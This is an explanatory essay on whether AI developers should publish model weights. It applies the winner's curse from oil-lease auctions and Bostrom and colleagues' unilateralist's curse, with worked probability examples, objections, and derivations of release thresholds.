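# Open-weight AI release and the winner's curse: when the most optimistic of many developers decides

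## What an open-weight release decides, and what the winner's curse is

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models. Each company decides for itself whether to publish, based on its own estimate of the benefits and harms, and these estimates differ. If one release is enough to make a capability available to everyone, the company with the most favourable estimate decides for all the others, including any that judged the capability too dangerous to share. Economists have studied a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's curse, since the 1970s. The winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

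### What publishing the weights does

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that it uses to turn an input into a response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, describes a scale of how openly developers share their models. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. With hosted access, people use it through an app or website. A programming interface lets other firms' software send requests to it, and some developers also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for a particular purpose. The developer keeps control of the weights in all these cases, whereas with open weights the user has a copy. A few developers also publish the training code and data, and the label "open source" really fits only those releases. It doesn't fit Meta's Llama models, for instance, which came with downloadable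 weights but without training code, and under a restrictive licence.

Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights controls what happens to that copy. A company that hosts its model can monitor use and repair a fault for every user at once. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep sensitive data on their own machine, adapt the model to a minority language, or study its behaviour more closely than a hosting company would allow. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers sometimes attach terms of use, but these are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out.

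Publication is also permanent. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. This is common ground in the policy debate. The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions on open models, accept that developers cannot control weights after release. Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, made the same point in its response to the letter. The point of no return can be precise. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, unveiled the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November. Moonshot could still have decided to withhold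 them during those twelve days.

Developers train different models, but they can face the same choice about whether to make a given level of capability public, such as the ability to find and exploit software flaws to a certain standard. Once one developer has published a model at that level, the capability is public, whatever the others do with theirs. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue meant to support technical standards for AI, lists a case in which developers with similar models disagree about precautions, one of them publishes without restrictions, and malicious actors use that model instead of the guarded ones.

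The level has to refer to a particular kind of task, because a model can be near the best in one field and far behind in another. According to *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. In October, the best open model for cyber tasks was six to seven months behind.

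### The value of a release

V is the benefit to society of making a given capability public, minus the harm. When V is negative, release is a mistake. The benefit includes cheaper access for businesses and researchers and better tools for people who defend computer systems. The harm includes misuse and the loss of any chance to reverse the decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of when open release improves welfare, counts that lost chance as a separate one-time harm, because nobody can recall copied parameters. It also assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove default safeguards, so safeguards on an open model reduce only opportunistic misuse.

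V compares the world with the release to the world without it, so the harm it counts is the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a model gives dangerous instructions that people can easily get from older models, its marginal risk may be small. V should likewise count only the added benefit, which is small if the model merely matches one already available. Marginal risk is difficult to estimate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can raise total risk substantially even if each increase looks acceptable on its own.

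Much of the disagreement about V concerns harm. In its response to the industry letter, Anthropic agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. It rejected the signatories' confidence that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example was biology, where it feared a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence would take years.

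So we can reasonably assume, as a simplification, that all developers agree on the benefit, B, and differ only in their estimates of the harm. If developer *i* estimates the harm at Hᵢ, its estimate of V is B − Hᵢ. Since B is the same for everyone, the developer with the lowest estimate of harm has the highest estimate of V.

Suppose four developers have models that have all reached the same capability. They agree that making it public would bring a benefit of 30, in arbitrary units. The true harm would be 36, so V is −6, but none of them knows this. They estimate the harm at 27, 33, 38 and 44, and the average, 35.5, is close to the true figure. Their estimates of V are +3, −3, −8 and −14, so three of the four would hold back. The first expects a gain and will publish if it acts on its own estimate.

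The simplification leaves out disagreement about the benefit. When developers disagree about that too, the most optimistic of them may have an ordinary view of the harm but overestimate the benefit. The selection works in the same way, on the combined error of the two estimates.

### Oil leases and the winner's curse

*Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) defines a private-value auction as one in which each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but the bidders estimate that value differently. Most real auctions have elements of both. A person bidding for a painting may want both to look at it and to resell it later. Economists usually treat offshore drilling rights as a pure common-value case, since the oil under a tract is the same whoever drills for it.

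The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil industry. In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from their leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They estimated that the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union", excluding the years before 1950, when land was much cheaper.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains their reasoning plainly. Suppose each company's experts estimate a tract's value, and the estimates are correct on average. Because oil is hard to measure from the surface, some estimates will be far too high and others far too low. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the tract often goes to the company whose experts overestimated its value the most. A company's estimates can thus be right on average across all the tracts it examines, but too high on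 average across the tracts it wins. A later paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, formalized the engineers' hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally than they had proposed.

The sales records are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Thaler reports that in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. On about a quarter of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen later found that 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 lost an average of $192,128 each, and that 62% were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with different assumptions about prices and interest, and concluded that the companies made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most frequent bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

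Those figures have possible explanations other than the winner's curse. Average profits were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders, for example, but Kagel and Levin note that the companies may not have known how many rivals they had on a given tract, and most tracts drew fewer than six bids. Uncertainties like this led economists to run laboratory experiments, where the experimenter knows the true value. In the first such experiment, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' estimates were too low on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth.

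### How large the error is

In the four-bidder example, each bidder's estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −12 and +12. Each bidder's error averages zero, so no bidder is biased.

But the highest of the four estimates exceeds the true value by 7.2 on average. The four errors are random points between −12 and +12, and they divide this 24-unit range into five gaps that average 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 units each. The highest error is therefore, on average, 4.8 below the top of the range, at 12 − 4.8 = 7.2. The highest estimate is below the true value only if all four bidders underestimate, which happens once in sixteen auctions.

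The general formula in Kagel and Levin gives the same answer. With *n* bidders and errors of at most ε in either direction, the highest estimate is too high by ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which here is 12 × 3/5 = 7.2. This average overestimate is zero for a single bidder and rises to 9 for seven. It grows with the number of bidders even though each bidder is as accurate as before.

The result does not depend much on the flat distribution of errors. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a general theory of how selection procedures pass on the errors of judges, gives the equivalent formula for bell-shaped errors. For four bidders with the same spread as in the example, it yields about 7.1. Arbuzov also states the assumption behind both calculations, that bidders take their estimates at face value. A bidder who expects the curse can bid lower to allow for it.

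### From the auction to the release

The parts of an oil-lease auction have counterparts in a decision about open weights:

| | Oil-lease auction | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders | Companies competing for a tract | Developers whose models have reached the capability |
| Prize | The value of the oil, the same for every company | V, the same whichever developer publishes |
| Estimate | The experts' valuation of the tract | The developer's judgment of benefit and harm |
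| Winning | Making the highest bid | Publishing when no other developer would |

If the four developers make the same errors as the four bidders and the true V is still −6, the highest estimate of V will average −6 + 7.2 = +1.2. In a typical case, then, the most optimistic developer expects a small gain from a release that would do net harm. Thaler distinguishes winners who lose money from winners who profit less than they expected, and releases can go wrong in both ways. A capability with a positive V may do less good than its publisher hoped. The example shows the serious case, in which the error changes the sign of the estimate and a harmful release looks beneficial.

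"Winning" needs a careful definition here, because a release has no price and several developers may publish. A developer's choice is decisive, meaning that it changes the outcome, only if no other developer would release. In that case, all the others have considered the same question and decided against releasing, which is evidence about V that a developer ignores if it relies only on its own estimate.

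In late 2026, more than four developers could publish model weights. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. The leading American one was Ergo, released two days earlier (Amazon, 2026), at about six months behind. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta, Thinking Machines and Nvidia also publish weights, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could publish stronger models than any of these.

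The evidence for the winner's curse comes from auctions of oil leases, jars of coins and other items, so applying it to AI developers extends it to a new case. In the closest theoretical work, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found the same structure wherever any one of several well-meaning agents can act for all of them. Their examples include a dangerous virus and the cooling of the atmosphere, and their model is not specific to AI.

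The analogy is also imperfect in three ways that affect its conclusions. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, whereas society bears most of the loss from a harmful release. An auction ends when somebody wins the tract, but one release may be followed by others, so a developer that holds back may only delay when the capability becomes public. Oil companies bidding for a tract all want the same thing from it, while developers may have different motives for releasing a model. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an industry analysis, describes Nvidia as publishing models to sell hardware, and Alibaba and Google as building them partly to bring business to their cloud services. A developer with such a motive could estimate V correctly, find it negative and publish anyway.

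## The view that independent judgment produces too many releases

Suppose instead that developers have no commercial motive, and each one releases its model only if it believes the release would benefit society. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such a group would still act too often, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member can act for everybody and each relies on its own judgment. Open-weight release fits that description, so on this view we should expect too many harmful releases even from careful and honest developers.

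### The chance of a mistaken release

A naive developer releases whenever its own estimate of V is positive. Its estimate is the true V plus an error. If V is negative, the developer releases by mistake when the error pushes the estimate above zero.

In the earlier example of four developers, the true V was −6 and each error was equally likely to fall anywhere between −12 and +12. A developer releases if its error exceeds +6, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance that all four hold back is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. At least one developer therefore releases, which is the wrong result, about 68% of the time, even though each developer is right 75% of the time.

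Bostrom and colleagues give the general formula. Let F(x) be the probability that a developer's error is x or less. A developer holds back if its error is −V or less, and the probability of that is F(−V). If N developers err independently, the probability that they all hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one of them releases, so the chance of a mistaken release is

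P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Their own illustration uses normal errors, which follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of the estimates then fall within one unit of the truth. They set V at −1, so the net harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, which means that a developer acting alone releases by mistake 15.9% of the time. Larger groups do worse:

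| Developers able to release (N) | All hold back | At least one releases by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 20 | 3% | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with just four agents, but the exact figure for four is slightly under 50%, and it takes five to exceed it. As N grows, P approaches certainty, because a number below 1 shrinks towards zero when repeatedly multiplied by itself. They note one exception, which occurs when errors have a maximum size and V is further below zero than that maximum, so nobody can make a large enough mistake. For instance, if errors are at most 12, no number of naive developers would release a capability with a V of −13.

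Several developers sometimes reach similar levels of capability. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025 and found it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to misuse. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, so at least three developers reached this level, and all three published their models.

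The formula also gives the chance of release when V is positive. If V is +1, each developer wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but all four do so together in fewer than one case in a thousand. This gives the first result of the running example, with a single developer for comparison:

| Chance of release | V = −1 | V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four naive developers | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| One naive developer | 15.9% | 84.1% |

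A group of naive developers is therefore very likely to release beneficial capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as the flipside of the curse. If one state learned how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend and shared its methods, other states would probably adopt them.

Four naive developers can do better or worse than one, depending on what share of the capabilities they consider are beneficial. If V is −1 half the time and +1 half the time, the single developer averages a gain of 0.34 per capability and the four average 0.25, so adding three equally competent and well-meaning developers makes society worse off. If more than about 68% of the capabilities are beneficial, the four do better, because they almost never miss a good release.

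Release becomes less likely as V falls. At least one of four naive developers releases in 8.8% of cases when V is −2, and in about 0.5% when V is −3. The expected loss (the net harm times the chance of release) is greatest when V is close to −1, so the curse is near its worst in the running example. But these figures assume that the errors stay the same size. If V is −2 and the errors are twice as large, the chance of release returns to 49.9%. Developers can therefore be as likely to release something very harmful as something mildly harmful if they know much less about it.

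### Why good intentions do not prevent it

The developers in this model disagree only about what V is. None of them is selfish, since they all want to release only when V is positive.

The result also doesn't depend on any developer being biased. Each one overestimates V as often as it underestimates it, and the group is biased only because one favourable estimate is enough for release. A tendency towards optimism would be a different problem, since it might lead even a single developer to release something very harmful. The result does depend on developers being naive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post on the game theory, accepts the formal result but stresses that it applies only to agents who follow their own impression without asking what it would imply if their choice were decisive.

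Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse with a result the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. The survey *Jury Theorems* explains that such results are central to the argument that democracies can make good decisions. Averaging estimates has a similar benefit. In the running example, the average of four estimates typically misses the true V by about half a unit, and the average of twenty by less than a quarter. The highest of four estimates, however, is too high by 1.03 units on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. A larger group has more information about V, but under independent release the extra members mainly increase the chance of an extreme error.

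The same problem occurs in reverse when any one party can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld would have released him if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest and unusually low estimate of what the resolution would achieve.

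If the four developers required unanimous agreement before any release, they would almost never release when V is −1. When V is +1, at least one of them would object in 49.9% of cases, so they would lose about half of the beneficial releases. The forum post *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* applies the same reasoning to censorship. If any member of a review board can stop a publication, the most pessimistic reviewer decides. A safety board for open models would have the same defect if any member could block a release.

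### When nobody can undo the mistake

The curse applies even to reversible actions. If others can undo a mistake, the damage is smaller and consists mostly of wasted effort and whatever harm occurs before anyone notices. Bostrom and colleagues also mention that agents might waste effort in a prolonged conflict, with some repeatedly doing what others undo.

Several of their historical cases involve irreversible steps. In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, and said that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

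Joseph Rotblat's case is closer to publishing a model. In 1939 the Polish physicist realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction. He assumed that other scientists were making the same discovery, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb justified sharing the idea, and by confiding in colleagues he started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could not take the information back.

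In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the laboratory creation of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, was another case of the curse. He imagined one scientist in a hundred choosing to pursue research that the rest would leave alone.

People may discover a dangerous capability in an open-weight model only after its weights are published. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concedes this, even though it argues for open release.

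Irreversibility also increases the chance of a mistaken release over time, because a developer that holds back can reconsider later, but one that publishes can't undo it. Suppose that the four developers judge the same capability twice, with independent errors each time. When V is −1, the chance that at least one releases rises from 49.9% to 75%, the same as for eight developers judging once. Real reviews would repeat some of the old errors, so the increase would be smaller, and new evidence might make the second review more accurate. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), which discusses strategy in the effective altruism movement, argues more generally that high uncertainty is often a reason to avoid or postpone decisions of this kind.

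### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as the remedy. It applies when people are trying to serve the common good and any one of them can act, or block action, alone. Under the principle, each person should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the group can expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. This does not require always following the majority. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply with the principle.

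One response is deliberation, in which the parties share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope of reaching agreement. This can fail if they do not know who the other parties are, if the information is dangerous to share, or if they still disagree after hearing everything.

Each developer can also adjust its beliefs. It asks what V is likely to be if its own estimate is the highest of all, and releases only if the answer is still positive. In practice, this means requiring a safety margin that grows with the number of developers.

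The remaining way is to defer in action. A developer can still believe that a release would be good but let the group, or somebody else, decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". To show how simple the rule can be, they consider one that lets only the tallest person able to act decide. This would completely remove the bias towards action. In the running example, mistaken releases would fall from 49.9%, the rate with four developers, to 15.9%, the rate with one. But the outcome would depend on one party's judgment, and nobody would accept the rule.

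They prefer rules that people already respect, or could agree on, such as a vote. Scientists and journals have adopted rules that did not begin as law. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until participants at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. Years later, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content.

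If each country decides separately, deferring to national law recreates the curse among governments, because the country that judges an initiative most favourably is likely to allow it. Countries have different reasons for favouring open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) connects the open-weight releases of Mistral, a French developer, with France's aim of AI sovereignty. It also suggests that governments may encourage open release up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. Unless they choose the same level, the most permissive government would decide for all the others.

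### Whether history favours mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses a problem for their principle, since much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied the opinion of their time. In their 2013 paper, they concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Their 2016 article omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought it should stay secret.

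Hornbein (2020) takes the objection further in the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to the list of people who did good by acting alone. He argues that society already discourages independent action in many ways, including loyalty to friends, loss of funding, lawsuits and prison. In his view, a general principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress.

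Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures. If the successes were rarer but more spectacular, the mavericks' record would look better than it was. They add that the world may also have been lucky. This is more plausible than it sounds, because the many separate decisions to pursue new knowledge may have amounted to one large bet on science, which happened to pay off.

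The most consequential reply is that people in the past may have been far too deferential to authority. If so, the curse would have pushed the number of independent initiatives closer to the right level, and removing it now would help only if that deference has faded. The 2013 paper compares correcting only one of these biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree. In the running example, if social pressure led each of the four developers to underestimate V by half a unit, they would release in 24% of cases when V is −1, instead of 49.9%, and still in 99% when V is +1. If the pressure lowered each estimate by a whole unit, and each developer subtracted another unit to follow the principle, they would miss half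 of the releases when V is +1.

There is little sign of pressure to hold back among companies that publish weights. They release models openly and compete for the lead, and many have signed a public letter defending open release. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about modern science, which rewards originality with honours and prizes. Developers who keep their models closed may feel more pressure to hold back, but they are not usually the ones who publish weights.

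Conformity can also make a group's beliefs worse. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), which models how beliefs spread among scientists, accepts that copying others is often sensible, since they may know something you do not. But in some of its case studies, conformity was bad for scientific belief. This is a good reason for developers to defer to others in their actions rather than in their beliefs. Developers that reach and state their own conclusions still contribute independent evidence, even if they do not act on those conclusions alone.

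The main weakness of the historical objection, when applied to open-weight releases, is that many of the famous mavericks took risks that other people could correct. If Galileo had been wrong, later astronomers would have found out, and hospitals could have abandoned Semmelweis's hand-washing if it had not saved lives. Society benefits from many initiatives when it can keep the good ones and drop the bad ones, but it cannot recall a bad set of weights once it is released. Petrov's case even supports caution, since he judged a warning of American missiles to be false and so helped prevent an irreversible step.

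Still, a reply to the objection has to consider the amount of harm at stake as well as irreversibility. Ellsberg could not take back the Pentagon Papers, and many people are glad he leaked them. Hornbein accepts that caution makes sense for weapons technology, though he thinks altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. So the historical record gives good reason to tolerate independent releases of capabilities whose worst effects are limited, even when they are permanent. It gives much less guidance about a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because few historical mavericks took a risk that large.

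### Whether conformity strengthens powerful groups

The 2013 paper also discusses the objection that a principle that helps groups act together will help groups that are already powerful, including harmful ones. The 2016 article no longer treats this objection separately. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks it best. If the bosses believed they were serving the common good and followed the principle of conformity, the cartel would last longer.

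The developers of the most capable AI models are also a small and powerful group. If they agree to withhold their weights, their customers have fewer alternatives. The industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights assure businesses that they will not be locked into a single provider. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain if weights were withheld, and could sincerely come to believe that withholding them is also safer. The post on the heckler's veto raises a related suspicion, that people sometimes invoke the winner's curse to protect an interest group's power.

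Bostrom and colleagues answer that the relevant group may be wider than the people able to act. Ellsberg, for example, might have imagined a vote that included the American public and concluded that he should leak the papers. Another reason they give for including outsiders is that some may be unable to act only because they thought the initiative was a bad idea and never prepared for it. Among AI companies, a vote limited to those with a capable model would leave out any that had declined to build one.

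Outsiders may not know enough to judge a release. Telling them how to make a dangerous virus, for example, would amount to releasing the information. This is less of a problem with AI models, because a developer can describe what a model did in tests without handing over its weights. Some test results would still be too dangerous to publish in full.

Pointing out that a release is permanent answers this objection less well than it answers the historical one. Holding back leaves the capability with the companies that already have it, and they may use the time to gain a lead that is also hard to reverse. But the objection applies mainly to agreements among leading companies. A developer can raise its own standard of evidence without coordinating with anyone, and its competitors remain free to disagree.

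### Whether institutions already contain the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks how often it matters in practice. He thinks institutions often deal with the problem even when individuals do not. Bostrom and colleagues had imagined one country cooling the atmosphere against the wishes of the rest. Armstrong finds this unlikely, because countries usually handle such questions through long negotiations where they share information and estimates of the benefits.

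He also gives an example from medicine. A researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria, but a computer screening suggests possible side effects. Other researchers are competing to find similar molecules. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages for detecting dangers. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but society gains from the attempts.

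According to Armstrong, the curse matters most where such protections are missing. One case is a small chance of an extreme disaster. There is little data about such events, so estimates depend heavily on each person's assumptions and vary widely. The larger errors make a mistaken release of something very harmful more likely. He also points to poorly regulated areas, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s, and to new technologies that nobody has yet learned to regulate. He names future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

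Armstrong's medical example, now ten years old, shows why publishing weights is a hard case. A promising molecule has to pass years of testing before patients can buy it, so an optimistic researcher is rarely decisive. An open model has to be tested before publication for the testing to prevent harm, and in most cases the company that wants to publish decides how much testing is enough. Armstrong also thought that smaller companies had less need to worry about the curse, because regulators could more easily remove their products afterwards. But regulators cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, whatever the size of the developer, so a small company with a highly capable model has the same reason for caution as a large one.

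## The view that careful developers correct for the curse

A careful developer remembers that its choice is decisive only if all the others hold back, and that its own estimate is then probably too high. On this view, developers that allow for this can avoid most of the curse without a vote or a regulator.

Economists call the equivalent adjustment in auctions bid shading. Suppose the four developers who estimated V at +3, −3, −8 and −14 had no reason, before testing, to expect one value of V more than another. The highest of four such estimates is too high by 7.2 on average, so a developer that assumes its estimate is the highest should subtract 7.2 from it. The most optimistic developer then gets 3 − 7.2 = −4.2, which is not far from the true V of −6, and does not release. Under this rule, no developer could release this capability by mistake, because that would take an error of more than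 13.2 and the largest possible error is 12.

### What winning tells a bidder

A bidder in a common-value auction pays only if it wins. It should therefore ask what the prize would be worth if it turned out to have won, which is usually less than its own evidence suggests. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, worked out the exact rule for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder with estimate x should bid

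b(x) = E[V | own estimate = x, highest rival estimate = x]

Here E[V | …] means the average of V in the cases described after the bar. The bidder acts as if its strongest rival had exactly the same estimate, because that is the point where winning changes from a gain to a loss. If the rival's estimate is lower, the bidder wins at a price below what the prize is worth on average. If it is higher, winning would cost more than the prize is worth.

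A release has no price, so deciding whether to release a model is more like deciding whether to bid at all. Milgrom and Weber show that when the seller sets a minimum price, bidders stay out unless their estimates exceed a "screening level." At that level, the prize is worth exactly the minimum price, given that every rival has a lower estimate. With the minimum price set to zero, the same rule can be used for releasing a model.

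### Deriving the release threshold

Suppose each of N developers releases only if its estimate of V exceeds a threshold T. Naive developers use T = 0. Let g(V) describe how common the developers believe each value of V to be among capabilities of this kind, before anyone runs a test. This is their prior. The average result for society is then

W(T) = ∫ V g(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one developer releases, as in the earlier formula but with T in place of zero. Bostrom and colleagues look for the T that makes W as large as possible. At that point the derivative is zero, which gives

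∫ V g(V) f(T − V) F(T − V)^(N−1) dV = 0

where f is the density of a single developer's error. The factor f(T − V) reflects how likely one developer's estimate is to fall exactly at T, and F(T − V)^(N−1) is the chance that all the others fall below it. The equation therefore amounts to

E[V | own estimate = T, all others below T] = 0

The same condition follows without calculus. Raising T slightly prevents a release only when one developer was just above the old threshold and all the others were below it. The change helps if these releases would have been harmful on average and does not help if they would have been beneficial, so at the best threshold their average value is zero.

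A developer that shares the group's aim has no reason to abandon this threshold if the others use it. Research on juries supports this. When a conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror can acquit, just as one developer can release. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let jurors' impressions vary continuously from strong evidence of innocence to strong evidence of guilt. They found that jurors settle on a common cutoff, and that only one such cutoff is stable when votes depend on the evidence. A result of Andrew McLennan's implies that no other rule shared by all the jurors would serve them better.

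### Two developers

For their own calculation, Bostrom and colleagues assume that V follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so half of all capabilities are beneficial. The errors follow the same curve, as in the running example.

A developer on its own would then treat its prior and its estimate as equally informative. If it estimates V at +0.4, its best guess is +0.2. This correction is sensible, but it is unrelated to the curse and doesn't prevent it. A positive estimate stays positive after the correction, so a lone developer's best threshold is still zero.

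With two developers, the best guess of V from both estimates would be a third of their sum, since the prior counts as a third observation, at zero. Neither developer can see the other's estimate. But one whose own estimate is exactly T can work out what the other's would be on average if the other held back. Before allowing for that, it expects the other's estimate to be around T/2, with a standard deviation of √1.5, or 1.22. Cutting off everything above T lowers the average to

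T/2 − 1.22 × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = T/2.45

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. The threshold is right when this average is exactly −T, so that the two estimates cancel out:

| Threshold T | Other estimate, on average, if it is below T | Expected V when decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.18 | +0.27 |

The top row shows the naive developer's mistake. A release that looks neutral to this developer would do a third of a unit of harm, on average, in the cases where the developer's decision matters. The correct threshold is 0.54, which matches the figure Bostrom and colleagues give.

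### Four developers

With four developers, Bostrom and colleagues put the threshold at 1, the size of a typical error. This is easy to check in the running example if V is equally likely to be −1 or +1. An estimate of exactly 1 is 7.4 times as likely when V is +1 as when it is −1. But the other three developers would all be below the threshold only 12.5% of the time when V is +1, compared with 93.3% when V is −1, so their holding back favours a V of −1 by about 7.5 to 1. The two pieces of evidence almost exactly cancel out, so a developer at the threshold should be indifferent.

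The running example now has a third row:

| Chance of release | V = −1 | V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four naive developers | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| Four developers with a threshold of 1 | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| One naive developer | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The four careful developers make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one developer alone. If both values of V are equally common, the careful four gain 0.42 per capability, compared with 0.34 for the single developer and 0.25 for the four naive ones. Perfect knowledge would yield 0.5. So adding three developers makes society better off, provided all four shade.

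Shading does prevent some good releases. When V is +1, the four careful developers miss about one in sixteen, while naive developers miss almost none. Careful developers miss more when the benefit is small. At a V of +0.2, the careful group misses 39% of releases and the naive group 3%. Each of these misses matters less, but a field that produces many modest improvements would lose a lot of them.

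### Developers that know only "good" or "bad"

The threshold works because a developer can tell a very favourable estimate from a slightly favourable one. Many safety tests give cruder results, such as a pass or a fail. Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied this case for juries in 1998, and their model also applies to release decisions.

Suppose that V is equally likely to be good or bad, with the same amount at stake either way. Each developer receives a signal that is correct with probability p, independently of the others. Let p be 75%, and suppose that all four developers follow the obvious rule of releasing if the signal is good. A developer with a good signal is then decisive only if the other three received bad ones. Its own signal cancels out one of these. The remaining two each favour a bad V by three to one, which makes the odds nine to one against release. The developer should hold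 back, so the obvious rule is not an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody would want to depart. For n developers, the chance that V is good in this situation is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

which is below 50% for any group of three or more.

But never releasing isn't an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever they saw, their silence is no evidence about V. A developer with a good signal should then release, since the signal is right 75% of the time. Once the others reason the same way, their silence becomes evidence again.

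The way out is for developers with good signals to release only some of the time. Let r be the probability that a developer with a good signal releases. Another developer then releases with probability rp if V is good and r(1 − p) if V is bad. A developer is willing to randomise only if releasing and holding back look equally attractive, which requires

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − rp)/(1 − r(1 − p))]^(n−1) = 1

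The left-hand factor is the evidence from the developer's own signal, and the right-hand factor is the evidence from the fact that no other developer has released. With 15 developers and 75% accuracy, r is about 15%.

| Developers | Release on a good signal | Mistaken release (V bad) | Missed release (V good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 53% | 43.5% | 13.1% |
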